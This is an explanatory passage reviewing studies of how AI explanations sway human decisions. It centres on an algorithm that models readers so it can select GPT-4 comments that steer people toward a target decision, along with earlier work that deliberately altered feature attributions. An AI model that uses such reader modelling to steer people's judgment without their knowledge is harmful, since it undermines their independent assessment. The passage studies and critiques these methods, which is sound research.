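Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained, so Kayser and colleagues could separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the diagnosis it supported. An explanation may correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. When the diagnosis was wrong but the explanation was relatively accurate, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

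The combination of text and heatmap was more useful. It raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong suggestions with poor ones, though nobody can arrange that in practice. The combination may have helped partly because a heatmap shows doctors where to look on the X-ray, so they can compare the text with the image. Some of the study's effects lost significance after Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, but this benefit remained significant.

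Experienced physicians can also misjudge written evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. Nearly half had at least ten years of experience after residency. They answered each question alone, then saw an LLM's answer with passages it cited from the medical literature, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and made a final choice.

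The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the LLM's help. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. The LLM alone was probably more accurate still, since it was right on about 87.5% of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the citations.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the LLM's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
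|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, LLM right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right at first, LLM wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The LLM was right on 92.9% of questions where a citation seemed supportive and 65.8% of questions where none did, so apparent support was a useful sign. But doctors who had answered correctly usually abandoned their answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one from the LLM. The doctors themselves judged whether a citation was supportive, and those already persuaded by the answer may have read the citation more generously. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the answers without citations, so they can't tell how much the citations caused doctors to change their answers.

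Other clinical experiments also give mixed results, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). Umerenkov and colleagues found that LLM explanations made physicians agree with diagnoses more often, although the explanations contained errors. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. Goh and colleagues gave physicians access to GPT-4 itself in two randomized trials. Access did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning in the first trial. In the second, it improved decisions about patient care, but physicians took longer.

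More experienced people seem less likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions, though they still sometimes do. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists deliberately wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms. With wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions had no written explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether experience also protects people from persuasive text.

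An expert's advantage also depends on what they can check in each case. A radiologist can look again at the shadow an explanation describes, and a dermatologist can reread the cited guideline. A loan officer can tell from experience that a comment gives a fact too much weight, but not whether this borrower will repay.

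## How an algorithm chooses which comments to show

After neither way of showing GPT-4's comments had significantly improved decisions, Li and colleagues wrote an algorithm to choose which comments to show. GPT-4 has already written a comment on every feature. For each case, the algorithm selects from these comments one at a time and stops when further comments are not predicted to help.

For the man from sales, the algorithm starts with his seven features, the forest's recommendation of "above $50,000" and GPT-4's seven comments. As the participant reads, the algorithm also receives the comments shown so far and whether the participant agreed or disagreed with each. It doesn't have the correct answer, which nobody would know at that point in practice.

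From these inputs, the algorithm estimates which answer is probably right, called the target decision, and which comments would lead the participant to it. A reader model, learned from the behavior of past participants, estimates the effect of each comment. For the man from sales, the algorithm looks for comments that make the participant more likely to follow the forest if the target is "above $50,000", or to overrule it if the target is "below $50,000".

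### Predicting how a reader will respond

The reader model represents a participant's view of a case as a hidden state. This is a set of numbers that nobody observes directly, but that determines how likely the participant is to choose each answer. The model has three parts:

initial state: P(h₀ | case, recommendation)

updated state: P(hₜ | hₜ₋₁, comment t, response t)

final decision: P(decision | h_T)

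Here hₜ is the state after t comments, T is the number of comments the participant reads, and the vertical bar means "given". The case and the recommendation determine which initial states are likely. Each comment then changes the state in a way that depends on whether the participant agreed with it. The last state gives the probability of each final decision.

In an example with invented numbers, the model estimates a 60% chance that a participant will accept the AI's recommendation of "above $50,000" for the man from sales before seeing any comments. The participant then reads a comment saying that the man's education makes a high income more likely and clicks "agree", which raises the estimate to 68%. The next comment gives his private-sector job as another reason. The participant disagrees, and the estimate falls to 65%.

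The new state depends only on the previous state, the latest comment and the response to it, so the previous state must already include anything that matters from earlier comments. The state is also uncertain, because two people who gave the same responses may still think differently about the case. The algorithm therefore keeps a probability distribution over possible states, which Li and colleagues call the state belief, and updates it after every response.

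The researchers fitted the model to 675 decisions on the income task and 600 on the recidivism task, all from the one-at-a-time condition of their first experiment. They used maximum likelihood estimation, which searches for the parameters that make the recorded decisions as probable as possible.

The random order of the comments in that condition was useful for fitting. If people had chosen which comments to read, those who already doubted a recommendation might have looked for comments against it, and the comments would have seemed to cause the doubt. Random order largely prevents this confusion, but not completely, because participants could decide when to stop reading after the required minimum.

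Li and colleagues tested the model by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts and predicted the decisions in each part using a model fitted on the other four. On average, the model predicted the final decision correctly 74% of the time on the income task and 71% on the recidivism task.

How good these figures are depends on how often people followed the forest's recommendations. The invented participant described at the start follows 79% of income recommendations, so for people like this, a rule that always predicts "follows the recommendation" would be right 79% of the time without using the comments. A model that is right 74% of the time improves on that rule only if participants follow the forest less than 74% of the time.

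The algorithm compares the same participant's likely decision after different comments, so its model must predict how each comment affects the decision. A model could predict most decisions correctly from the profile and the recommendation alone, yet be wrong about how a comment about education affects them. Cross-validated accuracy does not directly measure how well the model predicts these effects, so the main test is whether people decide better with the chosen comments than with random ones.

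The data also contain few examples of any particular sequence. Seven comments allow 210 orders for the first three, so each order appears on average in about three of the 675 income decisions, or fewer, since some participants stopped sooner. The model therefore has to generalize from similar sequences. An algorithm that picks the comment with the largest estimated effect will also tend to favor comments whose effect the model overestimates.

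A year earlier, two of the same researchers, Li and Yin (2024), built a simpler reader model in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They used the same income and recidivism tasks but showed people feature attributions instead of comments. Their model was a small neural network that took in the case, the recommendation, the attributions, and each feature's value multiplied by its attribution, which was meant to capture how an attribution draws attention to a feature. It predicted 74% of income decisions and 79% of recidivism decisions. The model did not need a state that changes over time, because participants saw all the attributions together.

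Li and Yin also used their model differently. Their algorithm adjusted the attributions until the model predicted that the person would choose the target decision. The only constraint was that the attributions still had to add up in favor of the AI's recommendation. The newer algorithm selects from a fixed set of explanations, so it can leave out any part of what GPT-4 wrote about the man from sales but can't change the wording.

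### Choosing which decision to aim for

To give the algorithm a better target than the forest's answer alone, Li and colleagues combined the forest's recommendation with a prediction of what people would decide without AI help. If the algorithm always steered people toward the forest's answer, they would follow the forest's mistakes too.

They trained a separate model for each task on unaided decisions from a pilot study. These models are distinct from the reader model, although both predict what people decide.

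| Model | What it predicts | Accuracy on income | Accuracy on recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader model | Decisions made with the recommendation and comments | 74% | 71% |
| Model of unaided judgment | Decisions made without AI help | 81% | 84% |

The percentages show how often each model predicted people's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. If people often misjudge divorced applicants, an accurate model of their unaided judgment will predict those errors.

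Li and colleagues then applied a method from Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. It needs the person's answer, a record of how often people give each answer when a given answer is true, and the AI's probability for each answer in the case at hand. The record is known as a confusion matrix. If the person answers i, the combined probability that the truth is j is

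P(truth is j) = φᵢⱼ mⱼ / Σₖ φᵢₖ mₖ

Here φᵢⱼ is how often people answer i when the truth is j, and mⱼ is the AI's probability for j. The denominator sums over all possible answers so that the resulting probabilities add up to 1. The AI's probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely are right. If they aren't calibrated, Kerrigan and colleagues correct them first.

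When a person and the AI disagree on a yes/no task, the formula's combined answer is the AI's if the AI's probability for that answer is higher than the person's usual accuracy, and the person's otherwise. This assumes that people are equally accurate whichever answer is true.

This rule can produce better decisions than the person or the forest would make alone. Suppose a well-calibrated forest assigns 90% confidence to its answers in 500 cases and 62% in another 500. It gets 450 of the first group and 310 of the second right, for a total of 760. A person who is right in 70% of each group gets 700 right. Following the forest in the first group and the person in the second gives 450 + 350 = 800 right answers.

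The gain depends on having a probability for each case. If the forest gave only its answers, a combination based on overall accuracy would always use the forest's answer when the two disagreed, since 76% is more than 70%, and would get exactly 760 cases right, the same as the forest alone. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that, for this reason, a weighted vote between two predictors can never improve on both.

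The tests used photographs, human labels and several image classifiers. On one set of images, the error rate was 4.62% for people, 6.10% for the classifier and 2.85% for the two combined. On a harder set of distorted images, the rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%, respectively. Ten labeled examples were enough to fit a combination that was more accurate than either the people or the classifier alone.

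### When a combination does not beat its members

The invented person who got 700 cases right made mistakes equally often whether the forest's confidence was high or low. Changing only the person, and keeping the forest the same, shows how much the combination depends on how the person's mistakes are distributed.

| Person | Right where the forest is 90% sure | Right where the forest is 62% sure | Right alone, of 1,000 | Combination right, of 1,000 |
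|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate on both groups | 350 of 500 | 350 of 500 | 700 | 800 |
| Struggles on the same cases as the forest | 425 of 500 | 275 of 500 | 700 | 725 |
| Much less accurate than the forest | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 600 | 760 |

If a person is right 70% of the time overall but struggles on the same cases as the forest, the formula still picks the person's answer wherever the forest's confidence is only 62%, even though the person is right on just 55% of those cases. The combination gets 725 cases right, fewer than the forest's 760. The formula fails here because it assumes that, among cases with the same true answer, the person's answers are unrelated to the AI's probabilities. A person who is right only 60% of the time does no harm but adds nothing, because the formula never picks their answer over the forest's.

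In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied how correlation and differences in accuracy limit the benefit of combining people with classifiers. In their study, 145 people and several classifiers labeled 4,800 distorted images. The estimated correlation between underlying scores for the possible labels was about 0.4 for a person and a classifier, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers. Combining a person's judgments with a classifier's could therefore help, but a mixed pair was best only when both members were similarly accurate. A large enough gap in accuracy would remove the advantage even if their scores were uncorrelated.

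Their test was demanding because a mixed pair had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. Two people together usually do better than one, so a mixed pair can fail this test and still beat both a single person and a single AI, which is all the target decision has to do.

Li and colleagues mention both limits and give an example of how errors can become correlated. An AI trained on past human decisions learns to make the same mistakes as people, so asking people again corrects little. A recidivism model trained on judges' past rulings would have this problem.

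A more recent criticism concerns what each partner knows. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that Kerrigan's formula can count the same evidence twice when the person and the AI see the same facts. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain profile earn more than $50,000 and the AI gives exactly that probability. A person who is right 70% of the time on average looks at the same profile and answers "below". The formula lowers the probability of a high income to

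0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.39

The combination therefore switches to "below", even though the person knows nothing about the individual beyond the profile and the correct probability is still 60%. Better AI probabilities wouldn't fix this, because the AI's probability in the example was already correct.

Nalisnick and colleagues varied how well an AI's confidence matched its accuracy. On the distorted images, where people and the AI saw the same picture, the best-calibrated version never gave the best combination of human and AI judgments. They also simulated people diagnosing skin lesions. When the simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while the AI saw only the image, better calibration improved the combination.

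A doctor who has examined a patient has this kind of separate information, but participants in the income task know only what is in the profile of the man from sales. In the algorithm, the "person" in the combination is also a model that predicts an answer from the case. The target can therefore be more accurate than the forest only where the forest's prediction from the profile is wrong and people's general knowledge tends to correct the mistake.

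That leaves some room for improvement, since neither forest uses its data perfectly. Li and colleagues report that Kerrigan's method generally gave more accurate answers on their tasks than the AI, unaided people or the other combination methods they tried. Li and Yin had found the same when they compared it with methods that crowdsourcing platforms use to merge workers' answers.

For other tasks, Li and colleagues recommend collecting pilot data first. If no combination of human and AI judgments is more accurate than the better of the two alone, they suggest always choosing comments that steer people toward the AI's answer when the AI is more accurate, and away from it when people are. This would save computation, but the algorithm would no longer distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. With an AI that is more accurate than people, it would select comments in favor of every recommendation,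 and any rise in accuracy could come entirely from people following the AI more often.

### Choosing the next comment

Once the target is set, the algorithm scores each remaining comment by how much it would raise the participant's chance of choosing the target:

U = log [ P(target after the comment) / P(target before the comment) ]

This is the comment's immediate utility. It is positive when the comment makes the target more likely, zero when it changes nothing and negative when it makes the target less likely.

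The chance of the target after the comment depends on the participant's response, which the algorithm doesn't have yet. Li and colleagues assume that the participant is equally likely to agree or disagree. If agreeing would bring the chance to 0.60 and disagreeing would bring it to 0.44, the algorithm uses the average, 0.52.

This assumption is convenient but can change which comment looks best. Suppose another comment would bring the chance to 0.70 after agreement and 0.30 after disagreement, for an average of 0.50. The algorithm chooses the comment with an average of 0.52. But if 80% of readers agree with each comment, that comment's average becomes 0.57 and the other's becomes 0.62, making the other the better choice. A later version could use participants' responses from the first experiment to estimate how often people agree with each comment.

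Choosing the highest immediate utility at every step can also lead to a poor sequence, because the effect of a comment may depend on what came before. The algorithm therefore looks ahead using a value function:

V(B, R) = max over r in R of [ ρ(B, r) + V(B′, R without r) ]

B is the current state belief, and R is the set of comments the participant hasn't seen. For each comment r, ρ(B, r) is its immediate utility, averaged over the states the participant might be in. B′ is the belief after showing r, again assuming that agreement and disagreement are equally likely. A comment's value is therefore its immediate utility plus the most utility that later comments could add.

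Suppose the forest recommends "above $50,000" for the man from sales and the target is "below $50,000". The reader model estimates a 0.40 chance that the participant will choose the target. Comment A would raise this to 0.52, and the best follow-up would then raise it only to 0.53. Comment B would raise it only to 0.46, but its best follow-up would then raise it to 0.62, which could happen if B introduces a doubt that a later comment confirms. The table gives the gains in natural logarithms.

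| Comment shown first | Chance after it | Gain | Chance after the follow-up | Further gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.262 | 0.53 | 0.019 | 0.281 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.140 | 0.62 | 0.298 | 0.438 |

An algorithm that considered only the next step would choose A, because 0.262 is larger than 0.140. Looking ahead, it chooses B. The total depends only on the starting and final chances, because the middle one cancels out when the logarithms are added:

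log(0.46/0.40) + log(0.62/0.46) = log(0.62/0.40) = 0.438

For A, the total is log(0.53/0.40) = 0.281. Both sequences start at 0.40, so the one with the higher total also ends with the better chance of the target. The cancellation is exact when the algorithm has a single probability at each step, but only approximate when it averages over several possible states.

After showing B, the algorithm can change its plan. It updates the state belief with the participant's actual response and recalculates the values of the remaining comments. If the participant disagrees with B, a different follow-up may be best.

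The look-ahead calculation averages the beliefs after agreement and disagreement and plans one follow-up for that average, although it could choose a different follow-up for each response. It may therefore undervalue a comment whose main benefit is to reveal what the participant thinks.

The algorithm stops when V is zero or negative, meaning that it predicts no gain from the remaining comments. Suppose the chance is 0.62 and two comments remain. If showing one would lower the chance to 0.60 and adding the other would raise it only to 0.61, the algorithm stops and the participant decides. If the second would raise it to 0.66 instead, the total gain is log(0.66/0.62), or about 0.06, and the algorithm continues despite the temporary drop. The value function as printed doesn't state that a planned sequence may end early, but the stopping rule only makes sense if it can. Otherwise V would include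 the harm from comments that the algorithm would never show.

Any expected gain is enough for the algorithm to show a comment, because the rule doesn't account for the reader's time. For example, it would show the follow-up to A even though that would raise the chance of the target by only one percentage point. A version for busy loan officers could subtract a small penalty for each comment and would then stop sooner.

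### What can go wrong

The reader model describes an average participant. The algorithm starts a given case with the same initial state belief for everyone, and distinguishes participants only by their responses to comments on that case. Someone who disagreed with every comment in the first 14 cases is therefore treated like a new participant in the fifteenth. If two people's true chances of choosing the target are 0.20 and 0.60, an average of 0.40 is wrong for both, and the comment that works best on average may do little for either of them.

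Li and colleagues found that the algorithm's benefits held across demographic groups and levels of AI knowledge, and they consider the average a reasonable starting point. They suggest adding information about each person, such as their confidence in the task or general tendency to trust AI. For example, someone already confident in their own judgment might need fewer comments to overrule a bad recommendation.

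Data about past participants also become outdated. People may grow more skeptical of LLM-written text as they see more of it, or a newer LLM may write comments that people respond to differently. Li and colleagues recommend updating the data continually, but once the algorithm is in use, it no longer shows comments at random. Comments against a recommendation appear mostly in cases where the target differs from it, so new data would mix the effect of the comment with the effect of the case. Showing random comments in a small share of cases would separate the two effects, but would leave the people who receive them somewhat worse off.

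Even a perfect reader model would do harm when the target is wrong. With the invented combination, which gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, this could happen in the other 200.

| Target compared with the forest | Target right | Target wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 667 | 107 |
| Different answer | 133 | 93 |

The algorithm would select comments against the forest in 226 cases, and the forest would be right in 93 of them. It would also select comments supporting 107 of the forest's 240 mistakes. The target is more accurate than the forest because it corrects 133 mistakes and introduces 93, a net gain of 40 cases. If the algorithm were very persuasive, it would bring people's accuracy close to the target's 80%, but they would also get many cases wrong that they would otherwise have got right by disagreeing with the target.

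Li and colleagues developed the method for tables of facts, where the features are already listed and GPT-4 can write a comment on each. Text and images have no such list, so the researchers suggest extracting features first. An LLM could identify features of a text, such as its tone and main subjects, and then comment on those. For images, software could divide the picture into meaningful regions or identify the concepts it contains.

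The reader model can work with text. Li and Yin used BERT, an earlier language model, to convert sentences into numbers for their own reader model, which correctly predicted 76% of people's decisions about whether a text was toxic and 65% of their decisions about whether a text was biased. However, those experiments used attributions, so nobody had to choose which features to write comments about. The selection algorithm can choose only among existing comments, so if the LLM fails to extract the one phrase that makes a message threatening, the algorithm can't show a comment about that phrase.

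## Whether choosing the comments improved decisions

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm in a second experiment, which excluded anyone who had taken part in the first. After removing people who failed the attention checks, they had 447 participants on the income task and 397 on the recidivism task. Each person judged 15 cases under one of six conditions.

| Condition | What people saw besides the case |
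|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| AI alone | The forest's recommendation |
| Random order | The recommendation, then GPT-4's comments one at a time in random order |
| All at once | The recommendation and every comment together |
| Importance order | The recommendation, then comments one at a time, starting with the feature LIME rated most important to the forest |
| Algorithm | The recommendation, then comments one at a time as the algorithm chose them |

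Of the five alternatives, random order and importance order are the most similar to the algorithm condition. In all three, people read comments one at a time and clicked "agree" or "disagree" after each, so the clicking can't explain a difference between them.

The 15 cases came from a pool of about 500 on the income task and about 200 on the recidivism task. None were in the data used to fit the reader model or the model of unaided judgment, so the algorithm was tested on new people and new cases. If the forests were as accurate on these pools as on their test data, the pools held about 120 wrong income recommendations and 76 wrong recidivism recommendations. The results therefore don't depend on a few errors, unlike those of the study of logic questions, where everyone saw the same four errors.

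### Accuracy, comparison by comparison

The algorithm group had the highest average accuracy on both tasks. To test the differences, Li and colleagues used regressions that adjusted for each person's demographic background, knowledge of AI, and the number of correct recommendations they happened to receive. The last adjustment matters because, with 15 random cases, one participant may get 13 correct recommendations and another only 9.

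The table gives the p-values for the algorithm's advantage over each other condition, in accuracy and in overreliance.

| Algorithm compared with | Accuracy, income | Accuracy, recidivism | Overreliance, income | Overreliance, recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | <0.001 | Not listed | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Random order | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| All at once | Not listed | <0.001 | 0.014 | <0.001 |
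| Importance order | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.034 | <0.001 |
| No AI | <0.001 | <0.001 | Not listed | <0.001 |

Li and colleagues name the comparisons that were significant, so the accuracy gains missing from the table were presumably not significant. One missing gain is on the recidivism task, where the experiment did not establish that adding chosen comments makes decisions more accurate than showing the prediction alone. A court that already shows judges a risk prediction would care most about this comparison.

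The paper's text gives p-values and leaves the group averages to charts, but the p-values allow a rough estimate of each difference. The estimate uses the earlier formula for the smallest detectable difference, with the factor 2.8 replaced by the number of standard errors that corresponds to the p-value (2.04 for p = 0.041). If the six income groups were equal in size, each had about 75 people. If individual accuracy varied only by chance, its standard deviation was about 11 points, and the advantage over importance order was roughly 2.04 × 11.2 × √(2/74.5), or 3.7 points. The next table applies the same calculation to the other comparisons. Li and colleagues did not report these estimates.

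| Algorithm compared with | Implied gain in accuracy, income | Implied gain in accuracy, recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | More than 6 points | Less than about 4 points |
| Random order | About 5 points | About 6 points |
| All at once | Less than about 4 points | More than 7 points |
| Importance order | About 4 points | About 4 points |
| No AI | More than 6 points | More than 7 points |

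A gain of 6 points is about one more correct decision in every 17. That is a large gain for changing which sentences appear on a screen, and several times the average benefit of older explanations in Haag's review (about one point on this scale). But estimates that come from small groups and barely reach significance tend to be too high, so the true gains over random order and importance order may be smaller.

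In the table, the all-at-once group scored closer to the algorithm group on income than the AI-alone group did, so it was at least two points ahead of AI alone. On recidivism, it scored further from the algorithm group and was at least two points behind AI alone. Neither difference was significant in the first experiment. The second experiment had larger groups and could have tested these differences again, but the paper reports only comparisons with the algorithm group. It is therefore still unclear whether showing all the comments at once helps on one task and harms on the other, or whether both differences are due to chance.

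The paper also does not report a test of the algorithm group against the forest alone. The group was more accurate than people working alone, but complementary performance also requires the team to be more accurate than the AI. A bank that cared only about accuracy would need to know whether its loan officers, reading chosen comments, did better than the forest alone.

### Wrong recommendations accepted, right ones rejected

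Overreliance was significantly lower than in every other condition with AI advice, on both tasks. Among the studies of income and recidivism described so far, this is the first sign that LLM commentary helped people overrule a model when it was wrong.

With a standard deviation of 26 points, as before, the p-values imply that overreliance on income was 9 to 11 points lower with the algorithm than in the other conditions. Each participant saw about 3.6 wrong income recommendations, so a ten-point drop means one more error caught for every three participants. On recidivism, where wrong recommendations are more common, overreliance was about 14 points lower than with AI alone, or four more errors caught for every five participants.

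For a comparison with people who had no AI, Li and colleagues counted how often those people's own answers happened to match a wrong recommendation they never saw. On recidivism, the algorithm group agreed with wrong recommendations even less often than the people without AI did (p < 0.001). Seeing a wrong recommendation usually pulls people towards it, but here the chosen comments more than cancelled that pull.

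Underreliance did not differ significantly between the algorithm and any other condition with AI advice. The only significant difference was on the income task, where the algorithm group rejected correct recommendations less often than people without AI gave a different answer (p < 0.001). That difference is little evidence about the comments, because recommendations that are right 76% of the time should reduce such errors somewhat even without comments.

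A nonsignificant difference could still be real, and the accuracy figures suggest its direction. On the income task, a 9-point fall in overreliance adds only about 2 points to accuracy. If the gain over AI alone was really more than 6 points, most of it must have come from people following correct recommendations about 5 points more often. On the recidivism task, a 14-point fall in overreliance should add about 5 points to accuracy, but the gain was too small to be significant. The algorithm group may therefore have rejected a few more correct recommendations than people with AI alone.

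So the algorithm probably helped in different ways on the two tasks. With the better forest, people accepted more good advice and caught some errors. With the worse one, they caught more errors but may have rejected more good advice. By these estimates, discrimination rose by more than 0.10 on both tasks, whereas it barely changed in the car-price study by Mishra and colleagues.

### Fewer comments or better ones

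People in the algorithm condition also read less. The table shows the average number of comments per case, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Condition | Income (7 comments available) | Recidivism (8 available) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 4.88 (1.79) | 4.71 (1.89) |
| Importance order | 4.87 (1.03) | 3.72 (1.33) |
| Algorithm | 2.99 (1.51) | 2.50 (1.19) |

The algorithm used significantly fewer comments than either alternative on both tasks (p < 0.001). On the income task, it used almost two fewer per case. At the length of the printed example, that is about 65 fewer words, or 16 seconds less reading for someone who reads every comment. Li and colleagues suggest that having fewer comments reduced mental effort and saved time, but they did not report reading times for each condition or a measure of effort.

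People read less when the algorithm chose the comments partly because it applied its own stopping rule, whereas people in the random and importance conditions could keep reading after the required minimum. The lower number is therefore not evidence that people felt they had read enough.

The accuracy results are hard to interpret because the algorithm group saw both different comments and fewer of them, and either difference could have helped. If people decide worse when they have too much to read, any method that stopped after three comments might have done as well without the elaborate model of the reader.

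Li and colleagues ran a further experiment to settle this. They again compared the algorithm with random order and importance order, with 50 people in each condition on each task. In the random-order and importance-order conditions, they fixed the number of comments to match the algorithm's average. People in those conditions saw three comments per case on income and either two or three on recidivism, with the number chosen at random.

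| Algorithm compared with | Accuracy, income | Accuracy, recidivism | Overreliance, income | Overreliance, recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, same number | 0.044 | <0.001 | 0.042 | 0.004 |
| Importance order, same number | 0.032 | 0.012 | Not listed | Not listed |

The algorithm's advantage in accuracy remained when the average number of comments was equal. By the same rough calculation, it was between 4 and 5 points on income. On recidivism, it was about 6 points over importance order and more than 8 over random order. Showing fewer comments can't alone explain this, so which comments people saw must have mattered.

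However, the groups were matched only on the average number of comments. The algorithm can show one comment on an easy case and five on a difficult one, while the other groups got nearly the same number every time. Some of the algorithm's remaining advantage may come from showing more comments on the cases that needed them. A stricter test would give each case in the random condition the same number of comments the algorithm had shown for that case.

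The follow-up reports a significant reduction in overreliance relative to random order, but none relative to importance order. With 50 people per group, it could easily have missed a difference of less than about 15 points, so the lack of a reported reduction relative to importance order is weak evidence either way.

### Why importance order was not enough

In both experiments and on both tasks, people decided less accurately when they saw the comments in importance order than when the algorithm chose them. Importance order uses real information about the forest, which the algorithm's choice does not. It also addresses a problem with random order, which may put the comment that matters last.

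The likely reason is that LIME measures how much each fact influenced the forest's prediction. The most influential facts are good to read about first when the prediction is right, but when it is wrong, they are often what caused the error. Suppose the man from sales earns less than $50,000, but the forest predicted "above" mainly because he is married and has 13 years of education. Importance order puts GPT-4's comments on marriage and education first, and these probably favor the wrong answer. A comment that might have raised a doubt comes later, perhaps after the reader has stopped.

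Li and colleagues ranked features by the absolute size of their weights, so a feature that counted strongly against the recommendation could also appear early. But the forest recommends the option that the features favor on balance, so the features with the largest weights will usually support its recommendation.

The algorithm uses a reader model and aims at a target decision that can differ from the forest's. Showing comments in order of importance does neither, and the experiments change both together. Most of any improvement may come from the target. A much simpler rule could take the same target and show the most important comments that point towards it, without modelling the reader. If that rule did as well, the hidden states and look-ahead calculations would add nothing.

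If the target is more accurate than the forest, an even simpler alternative would be to show people the target instead of the forest's recommendation. None of the six conditions did this. The experiments therefore show that chosen comments worked better than the same comments in other arrangements, but not that choosing comments is the best use of what the algorithm computes about the case.

### How much weight the results can bear

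The main experiment compared the algorithm with five other conditions on three measures and two tasks, which makes 30 comparisons. If the algorithm had no effect, about one or two of these would still be significant by chance at the usual threshold. Li and colleagues do not mention correcting for this or registering an analysis plan in advance.

A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. If the five comparisons for each measure and task are treated as one family, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.01.

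| Result in the main experiment | Comparisons that remain significant at 0.01 | Comparisons that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, income | AI alone, random order, no AI | Importance order |
| Accuracy, recidivism | Random order, all at once, no AI | Importance order |
| Overreliance, income | None | AI alone, random order, all at once, importance order |
| Overreliance, recidivism | AI alone, all at once, importance order, no AI | Random order |

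The correction is strict, and an effect that fails it may still be real. But the evidence that the algorithm reduced overreliance on income is thin. It consists of four p-values between 0.011 and 0.034, which are not independent because each compares a different group with the same algorithm group. If chance had put a few unusually careful people into the algorithm group, all four comparisons would have favored the algorithm.

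The follow-up adds evidence because it had a new algorithm group. Accuracy and overreliance both improved again over random order on both tasks, and accuracy improved again over importance order on both. Across the two experiments, none of the four accuracy comparisons with importance order is strong evidence alone (p = 0.041, 0.047, 0.032 and 0.012). But if the two methods were equally good, the chance of four significant results in the algorithm's favor would be about 1 in 2.5 million, assuming four separate sets of participants and no selective reporting. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the algorithm's advantage over importance order, even though neither of the main experiment's two results remains significant after the correction.

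The follow-up did not include an AI-alone condition, so the question most organizations would start with, whether to add this system to a screen that now shows only a recommendation, has been tested only once per task. In the income task, adding the system clearly improved accuracy, but it was less certain that it reduced overreliance. In the recidivism task, it clearly reduced overreliance, with no established gain in accuracy.

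As far as the paper reports, each task had one reader model, learned from 45 people on income and 40 on recidivism. A model fitted to different people might choose comments better or worse. These experiments don't show by how much, and repeating the comparison with new participants wouldn't either unless the model was also refitted.

The participants were again American crowd workers, paid the same small amount as in the first experiment. The median person finished in 9.3 minutes, which leaves at most 28 seconds per case, including practice. People in a hurry may be especially easily swayed by two or three well-chosen sentences that a judge with an hour for a hearing and a file of other evidence might ignore. Li and colleagues urge caution about applying the results to other groups or to decisions with serious consequences, where people may think differently, though they expect the method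 would work there too with enough data from such settings.

Both tasks also use short tables of facts, and GPT-4, a general-purpose LLM, wrote all the comments. Li and colleagues note that a specialized model, such as one trained for medicine, could give different results.

### The nearest thing to a replication

There is no known replication by an independent team. The closest evidence comes from Li and Yin, whose earlier algorithm altered feature attributions instead of choosing comments.

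They tested it on the income and recidivism tasks and on two text tasks, in which people judged whether a passage was biased or toxic. The comparison groups saw ordinary SHAP or LIME attributions.

| Task | Accuracy of the AI | People with altered attributions | People with SHAP | People with LIME | Was accuracy higher with altered attributions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | 77 | 86 | 65 | Yes |
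| Recidivism | 62% | 84 | 89 | 71 | Yes |
| Biased text | 79% | 69 | 60 | 59 | Yes |
| Toxic text | 86% | 46 | 88 | 85 | No significant difference |

People judging toxic text were already right more than 80% of the time with ordinary attributions, and Li and Yin suggest this left little room to improve. The group with altered attributions was also the smallest of the twelve, so a modest gain would have been hard to detect.

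The gain on biased text usefully extends the idea beyond tables of facts, but in other ways the study is weaker support than it looks. It had no group that saw the recommendation alone, so altered attributions could have beaten SHAP and LIME without being better than no explanation. Li and Yin also seem to have recruited the altered-attribution group later than the SHAP and LIME groups. If so, people weren't randomly assigned between them, and the groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment for age, education and knowledge of AI didn't capture.

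The two studies also share two researchers, a recruitment platform, two tasks and the method for choosing a target. If that method happens to suit these datasets, it would improve the results of both studies. An independent team could check this fairly cheaply by fitting a new reader model on a different task and comparing the algorithm with three conditions: the recommendation alone, the target shown openly, and the simple rule that picks important comments in the target's favor.

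## Whether chosen comments inform people or steer them

After their second experiment, Li and colleagues examined which comments the algorithm had shown. They counted a comment as supporting the recommendation if the effect it described pointed towards the forest's answer. For example, GPT-4 commented that ten years of education makes a high income less likely. That comment supports the recommendation only if the forest's answer is "below $50,000". The table gives the share of comments that supported the recommendation.

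| Situation | Income, first comment | Income, all comments | Recidivism, first comment | Recidivism, all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
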